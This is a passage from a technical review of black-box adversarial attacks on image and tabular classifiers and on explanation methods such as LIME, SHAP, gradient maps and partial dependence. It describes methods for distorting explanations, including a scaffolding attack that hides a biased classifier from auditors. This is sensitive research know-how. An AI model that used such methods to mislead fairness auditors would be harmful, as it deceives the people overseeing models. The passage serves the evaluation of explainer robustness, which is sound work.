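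Averaging over the better candidates and controlling the step size probably contributed more to CMA-ES's success than its best-known feature, the shape of its sampling distribution. With 3,072 values, the covariance matrix that describes this shape has about 4.7 million independent entries, and 10,000 queries can determine at most a fraction of them.

Differences between set-ups can be larger than differences between methods. NES failed on 10.2% of images in Qiu and colleagues' test on ResNet-50 but on only 0.2% in a test by Roith and colleagues, who could not identify the cause. They also reran SimBA, a random search that adds or subtracts one wave pattern at a time. SimBA succeeded on 86.9% of images, compared with 97.8% in the original SimBA paper. Its lead over NES in the rerun was partly due to a looser limit, since its average L2 change was 4.6 while NES had to stay within 3.0. Such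 problems are common enough that Suya and colleagues called their survey of black-box attacks a study of pitfalls in evaluation.

### Pulling a population together

Roith and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of a population, although not of a genetic algorithm. They study consensus-based optimisation, in which a set of candidates moves towards a weighted average of all its members. For a loss f that the search tries to lower, the average is

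c = Σ xₙ exp(−αf(xₙ)) / Σ exp(−αf(xₙ)).

At α = 0 every candidate counts equally, and at a very large α only the best one counts. In each step, every candidate moves towards c and receives random noise in proportion to its distance from c, so the noise shrinks as the candidates come together.

A small change makes this method very similar to NES. In consensus hopping, the candidates jump all the way to c and the noise is the same size for all of them, so each step samples around a single moving point. Roith and colleagues prove that with infinitely many samples and a smooth loss, consensus hopping follows the gradient up to a small error, as NES does.

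Their experiments match the theory. On targeted attacks against CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 0.05, NES needed 1,823 queries on average and consensus hopping 1,833. Consensus-based optimisation, which keeps its candidates apart for longer, needed only 494, and a simplified CMA-ES needed 840. All four methods succeeded on every image. Here, using a spread-out population was clearly more efficient than estimating the gradient locally.

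The advantage did not carry over to targeted attacks on ImageNet. On Inception v3, consensus-based optimisation failed on 3.5% of the images and needed 14,478 queries on average, compared with 1.7% and 10,164 for NES. Roith and colleagues suggest that averaging is part of the reason. Successful changes often lie on the boundary of the norm ball, and an average of points inside the ball tends to lie further in. Uniform crossover avoids this under an L∞ limit, because it copies each value from a parent and never averages +r with −r.

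GenAttack's narrow 2018 lead over gradient estimation is absent from later figures for the same network, perturbation limit and type of attack. GenAttack's median on Inception v3 was 11,081 queries. Roith and colleagues report medians of 7,651 for NES and 7,800 for consensus-based optimisation, and they quote 4,692 for CMA-ES from an earlier paper. All of these attacks searched a reduced version of the image. The comparison is rough because the images and targets differed between the papers, and GenAttack was allowed up to a million queries while the others were allowed 100,000.

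The choice of moves mattered far more than the number of candidates in the most informative experiment, which gave consensus-based optimisation the same moves as Square Attack. When the method gradually adjusted the positions and sizes of 50 squares, it failed on 20.9% of the images for Inception v3. When it instead added random squares to each of ten candidates, it failed on 1.2% and needed an average of 227 queries per success. Square Attack, which uses one candidate, failed on 0.3% and needed 197. On ResNet-50 and VGG-16 neither method failed, but Square Attack again needed fewer queries.

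To test whether the ten candidates helped one another, Roith and colleagues switched off the movement towards the average, so that each candidate searched alone. The attacks then needed more queries. Most of the benefit of moving towards the average may have come from abandoning poor candidates (selection) rather than combining candidates (recombination). Averaging different sets of squares weakens all of them, and the method worked better at a large α, where the average is close to a copy of the best candidate.

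Population-based methods did better on the one-pixel attack. The table shows the share of 1,000 ImageNet images whose label each method changed, with 10,000 queries for Inception v3 and VGG-16 and 40,000 for AlexNet.

| Search | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy noise | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
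| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |

Knowing the best colour at one position helps little in finding the best position elsewhere, so a search that starts from one point can easily get stuck, while a population covers more positions. Testing only the extreme colours at every position would take 401,408 queries, ten times the largest of these budgets, so a search is useful on images of this size.

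All these tests leave out model-based methods, which fit a simple function to the scores seen so far and search that function instead. Ughi, Abrol and Tanner compared derivative-free methods on targeted attacks in *An empirical study of derivative-free-optimization algorithms* (2022).

### Seven optimisers at default settings

A genetic algorithm did best in a more recent comparison. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) ran seven optimisers from one software library with default settings, a population of 500 and up to 500 iterations. They attacked a small network they had trained on CIFAR-10 and a standard ResNet-18 for ImageNet. The objective was to lower the score of the correct class, with a penalty α for the size of the change to the image.

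With a limit of ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 97.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. SHADE and JADE, two versions of differential evolution that adjust their own settings, reached 89.6% and 81.8%, and plain differential evolution reached 74.0%. A limit of 0.2 lets every colour value move by up to 51 of the 255 brightness steps, four times as far as in the GenAttack test. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 77 images, in which case the genetic algorithm would have succeeded on six more images than SHADE.

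The results without a penalty (α = 0) cast doubt on how much searching took place. Zarzecki and Arabas recorded every CIFAR-10 success at the first iteration, whichever optimiser they used. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 57.1% of the images, and its successful changes had a root-mean-square size of 0.111, close to the 0.115 of uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2. These successes therefore seem to come from the random starting population rather than from evolution.

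The α = 0 runs also seem to have ended early. In those runs, the genetic algorithm only had to lower the score of the correct class, and its mean objective value was 1.69. At α = 0.1, the mean was 2.63 even after subtracting the penalty. A search that ignores the size of the change should do at least as well on the unpenalised score as one that must also keep the change small. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that a moderate penalty guides the population towards the decision boundary, but an early stop would explain the figures more simply.

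The α = 0 results still give an estimate of what noise alone achieves. By that estimate, the starting noise fooled the network on 44 of the 77 images in the genetic algorithm's runs, and breeding added another 31. SHADE added 26 to its starting 43, and differential evolution added 11 to its 46. The genetic algorithm appears to have searched better than the others at this setting, but its lead depended on the penalty. At α = 100 it succeeded on only 63.6% of the images, behind differential evolution (74.0%) and grey wolf optimisation (79.2%), a method that moves candidates towards the best few found so far.

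The ImageNet test can't show which methods work better. It appears to use only 20 images, and at ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1 five of the seven optimisers succeeded on all of them. Differential evolution succeeded at the first iteration every time, so a few hundred noisy copies of each image were enough.

The success rates also don't show how many queries the attack needs. The paper reports that the genetic algorithm first succeeded on CIFAR-10 after an average of 4.2 queries. Each iteration has 500 candidates, so this number almost certainly counts iterations, which makes about 2,100 queries. The results tables show how the genetic algorithm ranks among other population methods, but they don't show whether an attacker should use it, because they leave out Square Attack and every method that estimates gradients.

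Zarzecki and Arabas argue that adversarial attacks need such global methods because the problem has many local optima. As evidence, they use a simple search that raises random pixel values until the label changes and then reduces each change as far as possible. Different random seeds produced different final images. The same would happen with a purely linear classifier, because many combinations of pixels cross its boundary and the order of the changes determines which one the search finds. The test therefore doesn't show that a search with a single candidate would get trapped in a local optimum.

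### What remains untested

None of these experiments removes crossover from a genetic image attack while keeping everything else the same. GenAttack's test of population size comes closest, but Alzantot and colleagues report no run without crossover. On 20 images, they found that larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries in total, and they settled on six candidates. Yoo and colleagues made a fairer comparison on text. Beam search, which never combines two candidates, usually matched the genetic algorithm with fewer queries.

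A fairly simple direct test on images would run the same genetic algorithm once with two parents per child and once with one, using squares as mutations both times, and run Square Attack on the same images. A targeted attack with a small perturbation limit would be the most informative, because initial noise rarely succeeds there and searches that keep a single candidate have the most trouble.

Comparing methods by query count also favours those that stop at one success. Dong and colleagues defend populations partly because a population can find many different failures of a model, or a range of trade-offs between attack strength and visibility. A search with one candidate returns one adversarial input and has to start again for the next, but the comparisons on images counted only the queries needed to find the first.

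## Why explanation methods are hard to attack with gradients (2017–2022)

The comparisons between genetic algorithms and other methods all concern attacks on a model's prediction. An attack on an explanation instead tries to increase the explanation discrepancy, whose gradient can be hard to follow even with full access to the network.

Gradient attacks on explanation methods can still work. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used gradients to change attribution maps without changing the predicted label. Their attack takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that increases the discrepancy between the original and altered maps, and keeps the image within an L∞ limit. It then returns the image with the largest discrepancy among those that still have the original label.

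They tried three measures of discrepancy. The first increases when the initially most important pixels lose importance, the second when the map's centre of mass moves, and the third when importance rises inside a region the attacker picks. In one example using the third measure, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it.

The main test used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. Random noise was a surprisingly strong baseline by one measure. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 brightness steps left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000, compared with an expected overlap of about 2% for two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 image. But the noise left the map's overall shape mostly unchanged, while the gradient attacks moved the highlighted area. The difficulty of the search therefore depends on how the attacker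 measures change in the map.

### A slope of zero

A gradient-based map is a first derivative of the score, so an attack that follows the map's gradient needs second derivatives. Most image networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero inside each piece and don't exist at the kinks between them.

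A single ReLU unit shows the problem. Let the score be ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the input (0.5, 0.1). The sum inside the brackets is 0.1, so the unit is on and the gradient map is (2, 1). Lowering x₁ by 0.06 turns the unit off and changes the map to (0, 0). But the map is constant on each side of the point where the unit switches off, so its slope at the starting input is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

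The remedy is to replace ReLU with a smooth function called softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), which bends gradually where ReLU has its kink. A larger β makes the bend sharper. For the same unit and input, the results are:

| Activation | Gradient map | Slope of the map's first entry with respect to x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (1.05, 0.52) | 1.0 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (1.46, 0.73) | 7.9 |
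| Softplus, β = 100 | (2.00, 1.00) | 0.02 |

At β = 10 the slope is clearly positive, so an attacker who wants to shrink the entry knows to lower x₁. At β = 100 the map is almost the same as ReLU's, but the bend is so narrow that the slope at this input is nearly zero again. A real network has thousands of units, and some of them will usually be close enough to a bend to show the attacker which way to change the input.

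Gradient×Input is a partial exception. Its map here is (2x₁, x₂), which changes with the input, but only because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. This change contains no information about where the kink is.

One unit can scale the whole map, but it can't shift importance from one feature to another, because the ratio of the entries stays at 2 to 1. This limits Ghorbani and colleagues' argument about dimension. For a score g(w · x) with a smooth function g, they show that changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign alters the map by a relative amount proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of fixed length, that sum can grow with the square root of the number of inputs. But the relative change is the same for every feature, and they rescale their maps to a fixed total, which would cancel it. A rescaled map can change only if units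 with different weights respond differently.

### The softplus copy

The published version of Ghorbani and colleagues' paper mentions the softplus substitution in a footnote. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used the same remedy and studied it in more depth. They wanted the explanation h(x′) to match a target map hₜ, taken from a different photograph, while the class scores f(x′) stayed the same. Their attack uses gradient descent to minimise

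‖h(x′) − hₜ‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where γ sets how much a change in the scores counts. In one example, a photograph of a dog ends up with the explanation of a cat.

The attack was tested on 100 photographs for each of six explainers, with a few thousand steps per photograph. The resulting maps closely resembled their targets, every photograph kept its label, and the class scores typically changed by about 0.001.

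The attacker needs the network's architecture and weights to build a softplus copy, and must also know how the explainer works. Huang and colleagues list the smoothing itself as one of the strong assumptions of white-box attacks. The evidence suggests that the need for access is the more serious restriction, because both groups searched on the softplus copy but tested the resulting images on the original ReLU network, and the attacks still worked.

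An attacker without the weights can't build the copy but can compare explanation maps at inputs some distance apart. A large network has kinks in many different places, so its map changes in many small jumps. Candidates in a genetic algorithm usually differ enough to fall on different sides of some of these jumps. A smoothed gradient estimate can also use them.

Softplus also works as a defence. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a softplus network whose gradient doesn't get too close to zero, a rescaled gradient map can change by at most β × C × d between two nearby inputs with the same score, where C depends on the weights and d is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along which the score stays constant. The single unit follows the same pattern, since the maximum slope of its first entry is exactly β. The bound isn't useful for ReLU, which corresponds to an infinite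 β.

They therefore suggest keeping the ReLU network for predictions but computing the explanation with softplus and a β of about one. On manipulated images this largely restored the original maps, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explainer were much less effective. The smoothed explanation takes one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 10 to 50 noisy copies, gives similar protection but needs more computation.

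### LIME and SHAP as search targets

For an image, LIME usually works like this:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels, perhaps 50 of them.
2. Draw random masks that each keep some patches and cover the rest with a flat colour.
3. Query the model on each masked image and record its score for the class in question.
4. Fit a linear function that predicts the score from which patches were visible, giving more weight to masks that cover less of the image. The coefficients are the explanation.

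In the last step, LIME minimises the weighted squared difference between the model's output and the linear function's, plus a penalty for using many features (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*).

The first step is not differentiable. A small change to the image either leaves the patches unchanged or moves whole pixels from one patch to another, so the boundaries change in jumps. Keeping only the few most important patches in the final step adds more jumps.

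LIME's remaining steps can be differentiated if the patches and masks are fixed and every patch is kept in the fit. Each coefficient is then a weighted sum of the model's scores on the masked images, with weights that depend only on the masks, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of the gradients of those scores. Computing it requires only first derivatives, which a ReLU network has almost everywhere. An attacker with the model's weights could therefore follow the gradient of a LIME explanation without making a softplus copy of the network. Each step of the attack would take one backward pass per mask.

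LIME's results are hard to reproduce because it chooses masks at random. Suppose an image has two patches, and the model's score is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.1 with neither. If LIME draws the masks "both", "first only" and "neither", the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.1. If it draws "both", "second only" and "neither", they are 0.6 and 0.2. The second patch's importance doubles although the image hasn't changed. With 50 patches there are about 10¹⁵ possible masks, so any practical sample covers only a tiny fraction.

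SHAP builds its altered inputs by taking some features from x and the others from background data. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, then fits a weighted linear function much as LIME does, but with weights from game theory. If the background data and feature combinations are fixed, each SHAP value is again a weighted sum of model outputs, which is differentiable if the model is.

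But both choices can be random. A table with 48 columns has 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion, so Kernel SHAP has to sample them. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) note that even the SHAP library's exact explainers pick 100 background rows at random if the data set has more than 100. Two runs can give different explanations unless the program fixes the random seed.

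### Access, slope and noise

A gradient attack on an explanation can therefore fail for three separate reasons, and each calls for a different response.

Whether an attacker has access to the model's internals depends on the attacker's situation, not on the explanation method. An attacker without access can send queries instead and use the results to run a genetic algorithm or estimate gradients.

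Some explanations have no useful derivative, even for someone with full access to the model. Gradient maps on ReLU networks have this problem, though replacing ReLU with softplus helps. SHAP values for decision trees have it too, and there is no equivalent replacement for trees. These explanations change in jumps, so a search can still make progress if it compares inputs far enough apart to have a jump between them.

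Random output affects every search, including genetic ones, but it does the most damage to gradient estimates based on tiny steps. If the discrepancy varies by 0.01 from run to run, moving one value up and down by 0.0001 gives a slope with a typical error of about 71. A genetic algorithm doesn't divide by a tiny step, though it can still keep a candidate that scored well by chance. Using the same masks for every candidate removes the noise from the comparison, but the search may then find an input that works only for those masks, so the final result needs a test with new ones.

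### Trees and the width of a step

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked XGBoost, a model with no usable derivative. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree compares features with thresholds, so the total stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold.

The study tested classifiers for phishing pages and three kinds of network traffic, with L∞ limits on input changes of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Its robustness index is the accuracy under attack, averaged over limits from zero to 0.3. HopSkipJump, one of the three attacks, uses only the classifier's predicted labels.

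| Data | Features | Accuracy without attack | Index under ZOO | Index under HopSkipJump | Index under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 48 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Network intrusions | 43 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Traffic from connected devices | 10 | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| Encrypted traffic | 83 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

The phishing classifier is vulnerable to Square Attack, although it would seem almost immune if tested only with ZOO. Square Attack used 150 queries per input, while ZOO could use up to 980 at each limit. Over five random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks was 0.53 to 0.58 on all four data sets.

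Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that ZOO fails because of the constant pieces, and that a larger budget wouldn't help. On the phishing data, ten times as many steps made no difference. But the two budget tests they describe varied the number of features and steps, not how far ZOO moves each feature when measuring a slope. Two of their other results suggest that ZOO might do better with larger moves. Random forests, which average many trees, also have constant pieces, yet ZOO lowered their index to between 0.65 and 0.92. HopSkipJump, which estimates a direction from random samples around the decision boundary, had some success against XGBoost on every data set. The experiment is strong evidence against measuring slopes over small distances, but weaker evidence against gradient estimation in general.

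The result also can't support genetic algorithms in particular, because Rajhans and Khawarev didn't test one. Square Attack follows a single candidate, so the result supports derivative-free search in general.

The table covers predictions, but Rajhans and Khawarev also measured how far SHAP values moved. They report that ZOO's changes rarely altered XGBoost's predictions but still shifted its explanations substantially. This is plausible because a prediction changes only when the input itself crosses a threshold that affects the output, while a SHAP value depends on many mixtures of the input with background rows, any of which can cross such a threshold.

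The stability index doesn't show how far the SHAP values move. It compares their average movement at each limit with their movement at the largest limit. Movement that grows steadily scores 0.5, and movement that reaches its final size at once scores close to zero, however small that size is. XGBoost's score of 0.11 on the phishing data therefore means that most of the movement had already happened at small limits. On the encrypted traffic under Square Attack, XGBoost scored as more stable than the random forest, although its SHAP values moved about ten times as far. That ratio is also hard to interpret, because the two models' SHAP values are in different units.

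### Altering the data behind the explanation

Some explanations describe a model's behaviour over a whole data set, so an attacker can manipulate them by altering the data instead of a single input. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) did this with what they believe was the first genetic algorithm for manipulating explanations.

Partial dependence shows how a model's average prediction varies with one feature. To draw the curve for age in a heart-disease model, an analyst sets every patient's age to 40, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other ages. In formula terms, the value at z is

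(1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ with age set to z).

The attack changes the other columns but not the age column or the model. In a purely linear model, changing them can only move the whole curve up or down. But if the effect of age depends on blood pressure, changing the blood pressures changes the curve's shape. Baniecki and colleagues subtract each curve's mean before comparing, so only changes in shape count.

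Each candidate in the genetic algorithm is a complete data set. Crossover builds a child from some columns of each parent, and mutation adds normal noise scaled to the spread of each column. Selection is by rank, which avoids the problem roulette selection has with negative fitness, and elitism keeps the best few candidates. There is also a gradient version for neural networks, which needs only first derivatives because the explanation curve is an average of predictions.

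They describe the gradient version as faster and more accurate and the genetic one as more general, since it works with any model and, in principle, with many other explanations. They don't compare the two on the same network. In their separate tables, the genetic algorithm seems to do better. On the heart data, it reached a distortion of 501 for a neural network, while the tests that appear to use gradients reached at most 134. But the networks may differ in size, and the second table doesn't restate the scale given in the first, so these results can't settle which search is better.

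With the genetic version, Baniecki and colleagues could compare different kinds of models. On the heart data, the distortion ranged from 2 for a linear model to 798 for a single decision tree, with a random forest at 20. These are mean squared differences multiplied by a million, so the lowest and highest values correspond to typical shifts of 0.1 and 2.8 percentage points in the predicted probability. The effect was more visible when the attack aimed for a particular explanation. By changing three columns, Baniecki and colleagues could move a model's apparent dependence on sex to about 0.5, which hid it, or to about 0.7, which made the model look unfair.

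"Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning" warns against using partial dependence for very complex models. For gradient boosting, which includes XGBoost, the distortion of the curve on the heart data grew from 1 with 10 trees to 321 with 320 trees. For random forests it fell from 62 to 13 over the same range, so adding trees doesn't always make the curve easier to distort.

The attack sets no norm bound on how far the data can move. Baniecki and colleagues measured afterwards how far the columns' distributions had moved in their examples and reported average distances of 0.021 to 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the age example, only two of the 13 columns had changed. If the average includes the untouched columns, those two moved by about 0.14 to 0.18 each, which is easier to notice. In *Fool SHAP*, a talk on his own attack, Laberge (2023) objected that the genetic algorithm doesn't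 account for closeness to the original data and that its crossover doesn't account for correlations between features. A child dataset can combine one parent's blood pressures with another's heart rates, and checking one column at a time wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

*Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2022) extended the idea to SHAP with an algorithm that works for any model and that Huang and colleagues describe as genetic. Laberge and colleagues manipulated SHAP without an evolutionary search. Their attacker chooses which real rows to supply as the background, without altering any of them. The average SHAP value is a weighted sum over those rows, so standard optimisation methods can find the best weights exactly, with a penalty for straying from the true distribution of predictions. An attacker who knows this much about the explainer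 therefore has little need for a genetic algorithm. The attack reduced the apparent influence of a sensitive feature by up to 90%.

### Altering the model instead

Slack and colleagues changed the model rather than the input or the data. Their attacker wants to deploy a biased classifier and expects an auditor to examine it with LIME or SHAP. Both explainers query the model on artificial inputs that often look unlike real cases. The attacker therefore trains a detector to tell the two apart, then uses the biased classifier for real cases and a harmless one for the explainer's queries.

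One test used records of 6,172 criminal defendants and a classifier that predicted reoffending from race alone. After the attack, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84%. When the harmless classifier used two irrelevant features instead of one, the attack worked less well on SHAP, which failed to rank race first for 67% of defendants. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features.

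This attack needs no search over inputs, but it requires control of the model, which an outside searcher doesn't have. The ReLU example and the attacks on photographs depend on an explanation changing sharply between two similar inputs. Slack and colleagues' method would work even if the explanation changed smoothly, because it makes LIME and SHAP explain the wrong classifier.

The attack works better when the detector is more accurate. LIME was easy to fool once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, passed about 0.8. SHAP could be partly fooled from about 0.45, but hiding race completely took a very accurate detector. The detector's mistakes also affect real decisions, because the harmless classifier then classifies a real case. The version built to fool LIME agreed with the biased classifier on every test case, while the version built to fool SHAP disagreed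 on 9% of the defendants and 25% of the cases in a data set on crime in US communities.

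## SAFARI and the search for the worst-case explanation (2022–2023)

SAFARI, which Huang and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2023, changes only the input, within a norm ball. Slack and colleagues' attack, by contrast, requires control of the model, and poisoning a partial dependence curve requires control of the data. SAFARI treats the classifier and its explainer as one black box that returns a prediction and an attribution map. Huang and colleagues built it to test explainers, so its genetic algorithm keeps searching for the worst explanation near a given image after it finds a bad one.

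### Two worst cases

The margin J, the highest wrong score minus the right one, is negative as long as the altered image x′ keeps the label of the original x. An indicator I_c equals 1 when J < 0 and −1 when J ≥ 0. With D as the explanation discrepancy between the maps of x and x′, the two searches are:

| | Same-label search | Changed-label search |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | largest D with J < 0 | smallest D with J ≥ 0 |
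| Fitness | I_c × D | J at first, then −I_c / D |

After the changed-label search switches to its second fitness function, a misclassified candidate scores 1/D and a correctly classified one −1/D.

The flaw in the printed roulette rule matters most in the changed-label search, which normally starts with only negative fitness values. The printed formula would move that population away from the decision boundary. The search did find misclassified inputs, so the program presumably handles negative values differently. Huang and colleagues give a GitHub address for the code, and anyone who rebuilds the search should check its selection step.

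The definition of J doesn't quite match the results either. It uses class probabilities, so J can't exceed 1, but the average worst-case margins for ordinarily trained networks range from 22 to 51. These are probably differences between logits. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so I_c is the same either way. But the choice between logits and probabilities matters when only probabilities are available, because a confident network would give nearly every early candidate a J close to −1, leaving the first stage little basis for choosing among them.

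The same-label search keeps the predicted label fixed but lets the network's confidence change. A candidate is still feasible if its score for the right class falls from 99% to 51%, and a changed explanation map may then accurately reflect the changed prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues set a stricter standard by also penalising changes in the class scores.

### When two maps count as different

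Huang and colleagues considered three versions of D: the mean squared error (MSE) between the two maps; 1/SSIM, where SSIM is an index that compares local brightness, contrast and structure; and 1/PCC, where PCC is the Pearson correlation coefficient. PCC is 1 when one map is a rescaled copy of the other, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. After inspecting maps for a few example images, the team chose 1/PCC for most experiments, partly because MSE varies with the image and its size. They call two maps inconsistent if PCC is below 0.4 and consistent if it is above 0.6.

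The reciprocal causes problems when the correlation is negative. Huang and colleagues state that D is never negative and give PCC a range from 0 to 1, which is true only of its absolute value. If the original map is (3, 1, 2) and the altered one is (1, 3, 2), the most and least important features have swapped places and PCC is −1. D is then 1 if the absolute value is used, the same as for an unchanged map, and −1 if it is not, which ranks the reversed map below the unchanged one. The search therefore favors correlations near zero over reversed maps, which could mislead a reader more than unrelated ones. Using 1 − PCC instead would give 0 for an unchanged map and 2 for a reversed one.

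The reciprocal also affects selection. If three candidates have PCC values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, their fitness values are 2, 10 and 100, and roulette selection picks the third 89% of the time. In the changed-label search, a misclassified candidate's fitness is PCC itself, so a candidate at 0.9 is only 12.5% more likely to become a parent than one at 0.8. That search may well stop further from its optimum.

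PCC doesn't depend on the overall scale of a map, so a map and a copy with every entry halved have a PCC of 1. This explains how the label can change while the explanation counts as "unchanged", even for Integrated Gradients, for which Boopathy and colleagues proved that the maps must change by a minimum total amount. Part of that change can be a uniform shrinking, which doesn't affect PCC. Their bound also covers the maps for the old and new classes together, while the definition of D involves only one map and doesn't specify its class.

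### Half a million guesses

Huang and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with simple Monte Carlo on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a data set of face photographs. They based the perturbation limits on how far apart images of different classes lie. The genetic algorithm ran with 1,000 candidates for 500 generations, and simple Monte Carlo drew the same total of 500,000 inputs. Both searched for the largest MSE. The table also gives max-sensitivity, the largest straight-line distance between the original map and an altered one.

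| Data set | Input values | Limit | MSE, genetic | MSE, Monte Carlo | Distance, genetic | Distance, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 0.3 | 1.549 | 0.271 | 36.1 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.03 | 42.436 | 0.589 | 328.1 | 38.5 |
| CelebA | 12,288 | 0.05 | 3.204 | 0.013 | 192.2 | 11.3 |

By MSE, the genetic algorithm did about 6, 72 and 246 times as well. MSE exaggerates the gap because it squares the differences. By distance, the ratios are 2.4, 8.5 and 17. The two measures aren't independent evidence, because the squared distance is the MSE times the number of entries in the map.

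Monte Carlo reached 42% of the genetic algorithm's distance on MNIST, 12% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CelebA. It fell further behind as the number of input values grew, which is consistent with the linear example of random guessing, though the networks and limits also differed.

A third measure, the local Lipschitz value, divides the distance between the maps by the distance between the inputs. The genetic algorithm led by factors of 5, 8 and 18. The paper gives the MNIST limit as 0.3 in the text but 0.1 in a table of the networks, and these figures help show which one this test used. Random draws from a norm ball with this many dimensions all have nearly the same length, so dividing Monte Carlo's distance between maps by its Lipschitz value should give that length. The result is 5.49. Uniform noise within ±0.3 on 1,024 values has a length of about 5.54, compared with 1.85 for noise within ±0.1.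 This test therefore almost certainly used 0.3, though others may have used 0.1. The match also suggests that the program did not clip pixels to the valid range, because MNIST images are mostly black and clipping would have removed much of the noise.

Simple Monte Carlo is the weakest baseline available. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the genetic algorithm with a random search that improves a single candidate, though such searches often did as well as population-based ones in attacks on predictions. They also didn't run a gradient attack on a softplus copy of the network, which would have given some idea of how close the genetic algorithm came to the true maximum for gradient-based explainers.

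### How common the failures are

A worst case doesn't show how much of the norm ball is affected. Huang and colleagues therefore also estimated the probability P that a random input from the ball causes a failure, either by changing the explanation (PCC below 0.4) while keeping the label, or by keeping the explanation (PCC above 0.6) while changing the label. Simple Monte Carlo needs about 1/P draws to see a single failure, so they used a method from reliability engineering called subset simulation:

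1. Draw a set of random inputs and score each one.
2. Set a threshold that only the best tenth pass.
3. Copy those inputs until the set is full again, then move each copy through a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back below the threshold.
4. Set a stricter threshold that a tenth of the new set pass, and repeat until the threshold reaches the failure level.

The estimate is the product of the shares that passed in each round. Eight rounds at one tenth each would give a probability of about 10⁻⁸. For changed-label failures, the early thresholds apply to J, and later thresholds apply to the explanation only once the labels have changed.

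The procedure resembles a genetic algorithm with selection and mutation but no crossover. Its purpose, however, is to produce an estimate, which will be wrong unless the random steps in each round spread the copies evenly over the region above the threshold.

The paper's sample counts overstate how much subset simulation reduces the computation. For same-label failures on MNIST, the paper reports 15,000 samples for subset simulation and 11.3 million for simple Monte Carlo at the same estimated error. But the 15,000 figure omits the random steps. It appears to represent six sets of 2,500 inputs, and the program would have moved five of those sets through 250 steps each, computing a new explanation for each input at every step. That makes about 3.1 million explanations, so the reduction falls from roughly 750-fold to less than fourfold. The reduction is still very large for very rare failures,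 such as changed-label failures on CelebA, which would take about 20 million explanations instead of more than 10³¹.

Huang and colleagues checked the estimates against 100 million random draws, which they consider accurate down to a natural logarithm of P (ln P) of about −17 or −18. But at −17, 100 million draws should contain only about four failures, so the reference value is rough. The method stops at ln P = −100, where P is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Direct sampling can't check a probability that small, so it is safest to read this value as "too rare to find".

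### Which explainers are hardest to fool

On 100 MNIST images, the maps from Integrated Gradients and DeepLift were the hardest to distort without changing the label. DeepLift passes credit back through the network according to how far each unit's activation differs from its value on a reference input. The maps from Gradient×Input and Guided Backpropagation, which passes back only the positive parts of the gradient, were the easiest to distort. In the changed-label search, the explainers performed similarly, though layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, did slightly better.

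Huang and colleagues attribute the same-label result to the use of a reference point. Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a path from that point to the input, so a sharp change in the slope near the input has less effect on the map. They suggest that this averaging also makes the map easier to preserve when the label changes. An explainer that returned the same map for every input would get a perfect score in the same-label search but fail completely when the label changes, so a high same-label score does not by itself show that an explainer is good.

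SAFARI also tested four explainers on four CIFAR-10 networks. Each cell below gives the worst-case PCC in the same-label search, followed by ln P for a same-label failure.

| Network | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.017; −20 | 0.038; −45 | 0.004; −36 | 0.021; −21 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.055; −13 | 0.117; −35 | 0.052; −16 | 0.071; −9 |
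| VGG16 | 0.077; −14 | 0.123; −53 | 0.113; −48 | 0.021; −44 |
| DLA | 0.074; −8 | 0.095; −29 | 0.008; −4 | 0.093; −10 |

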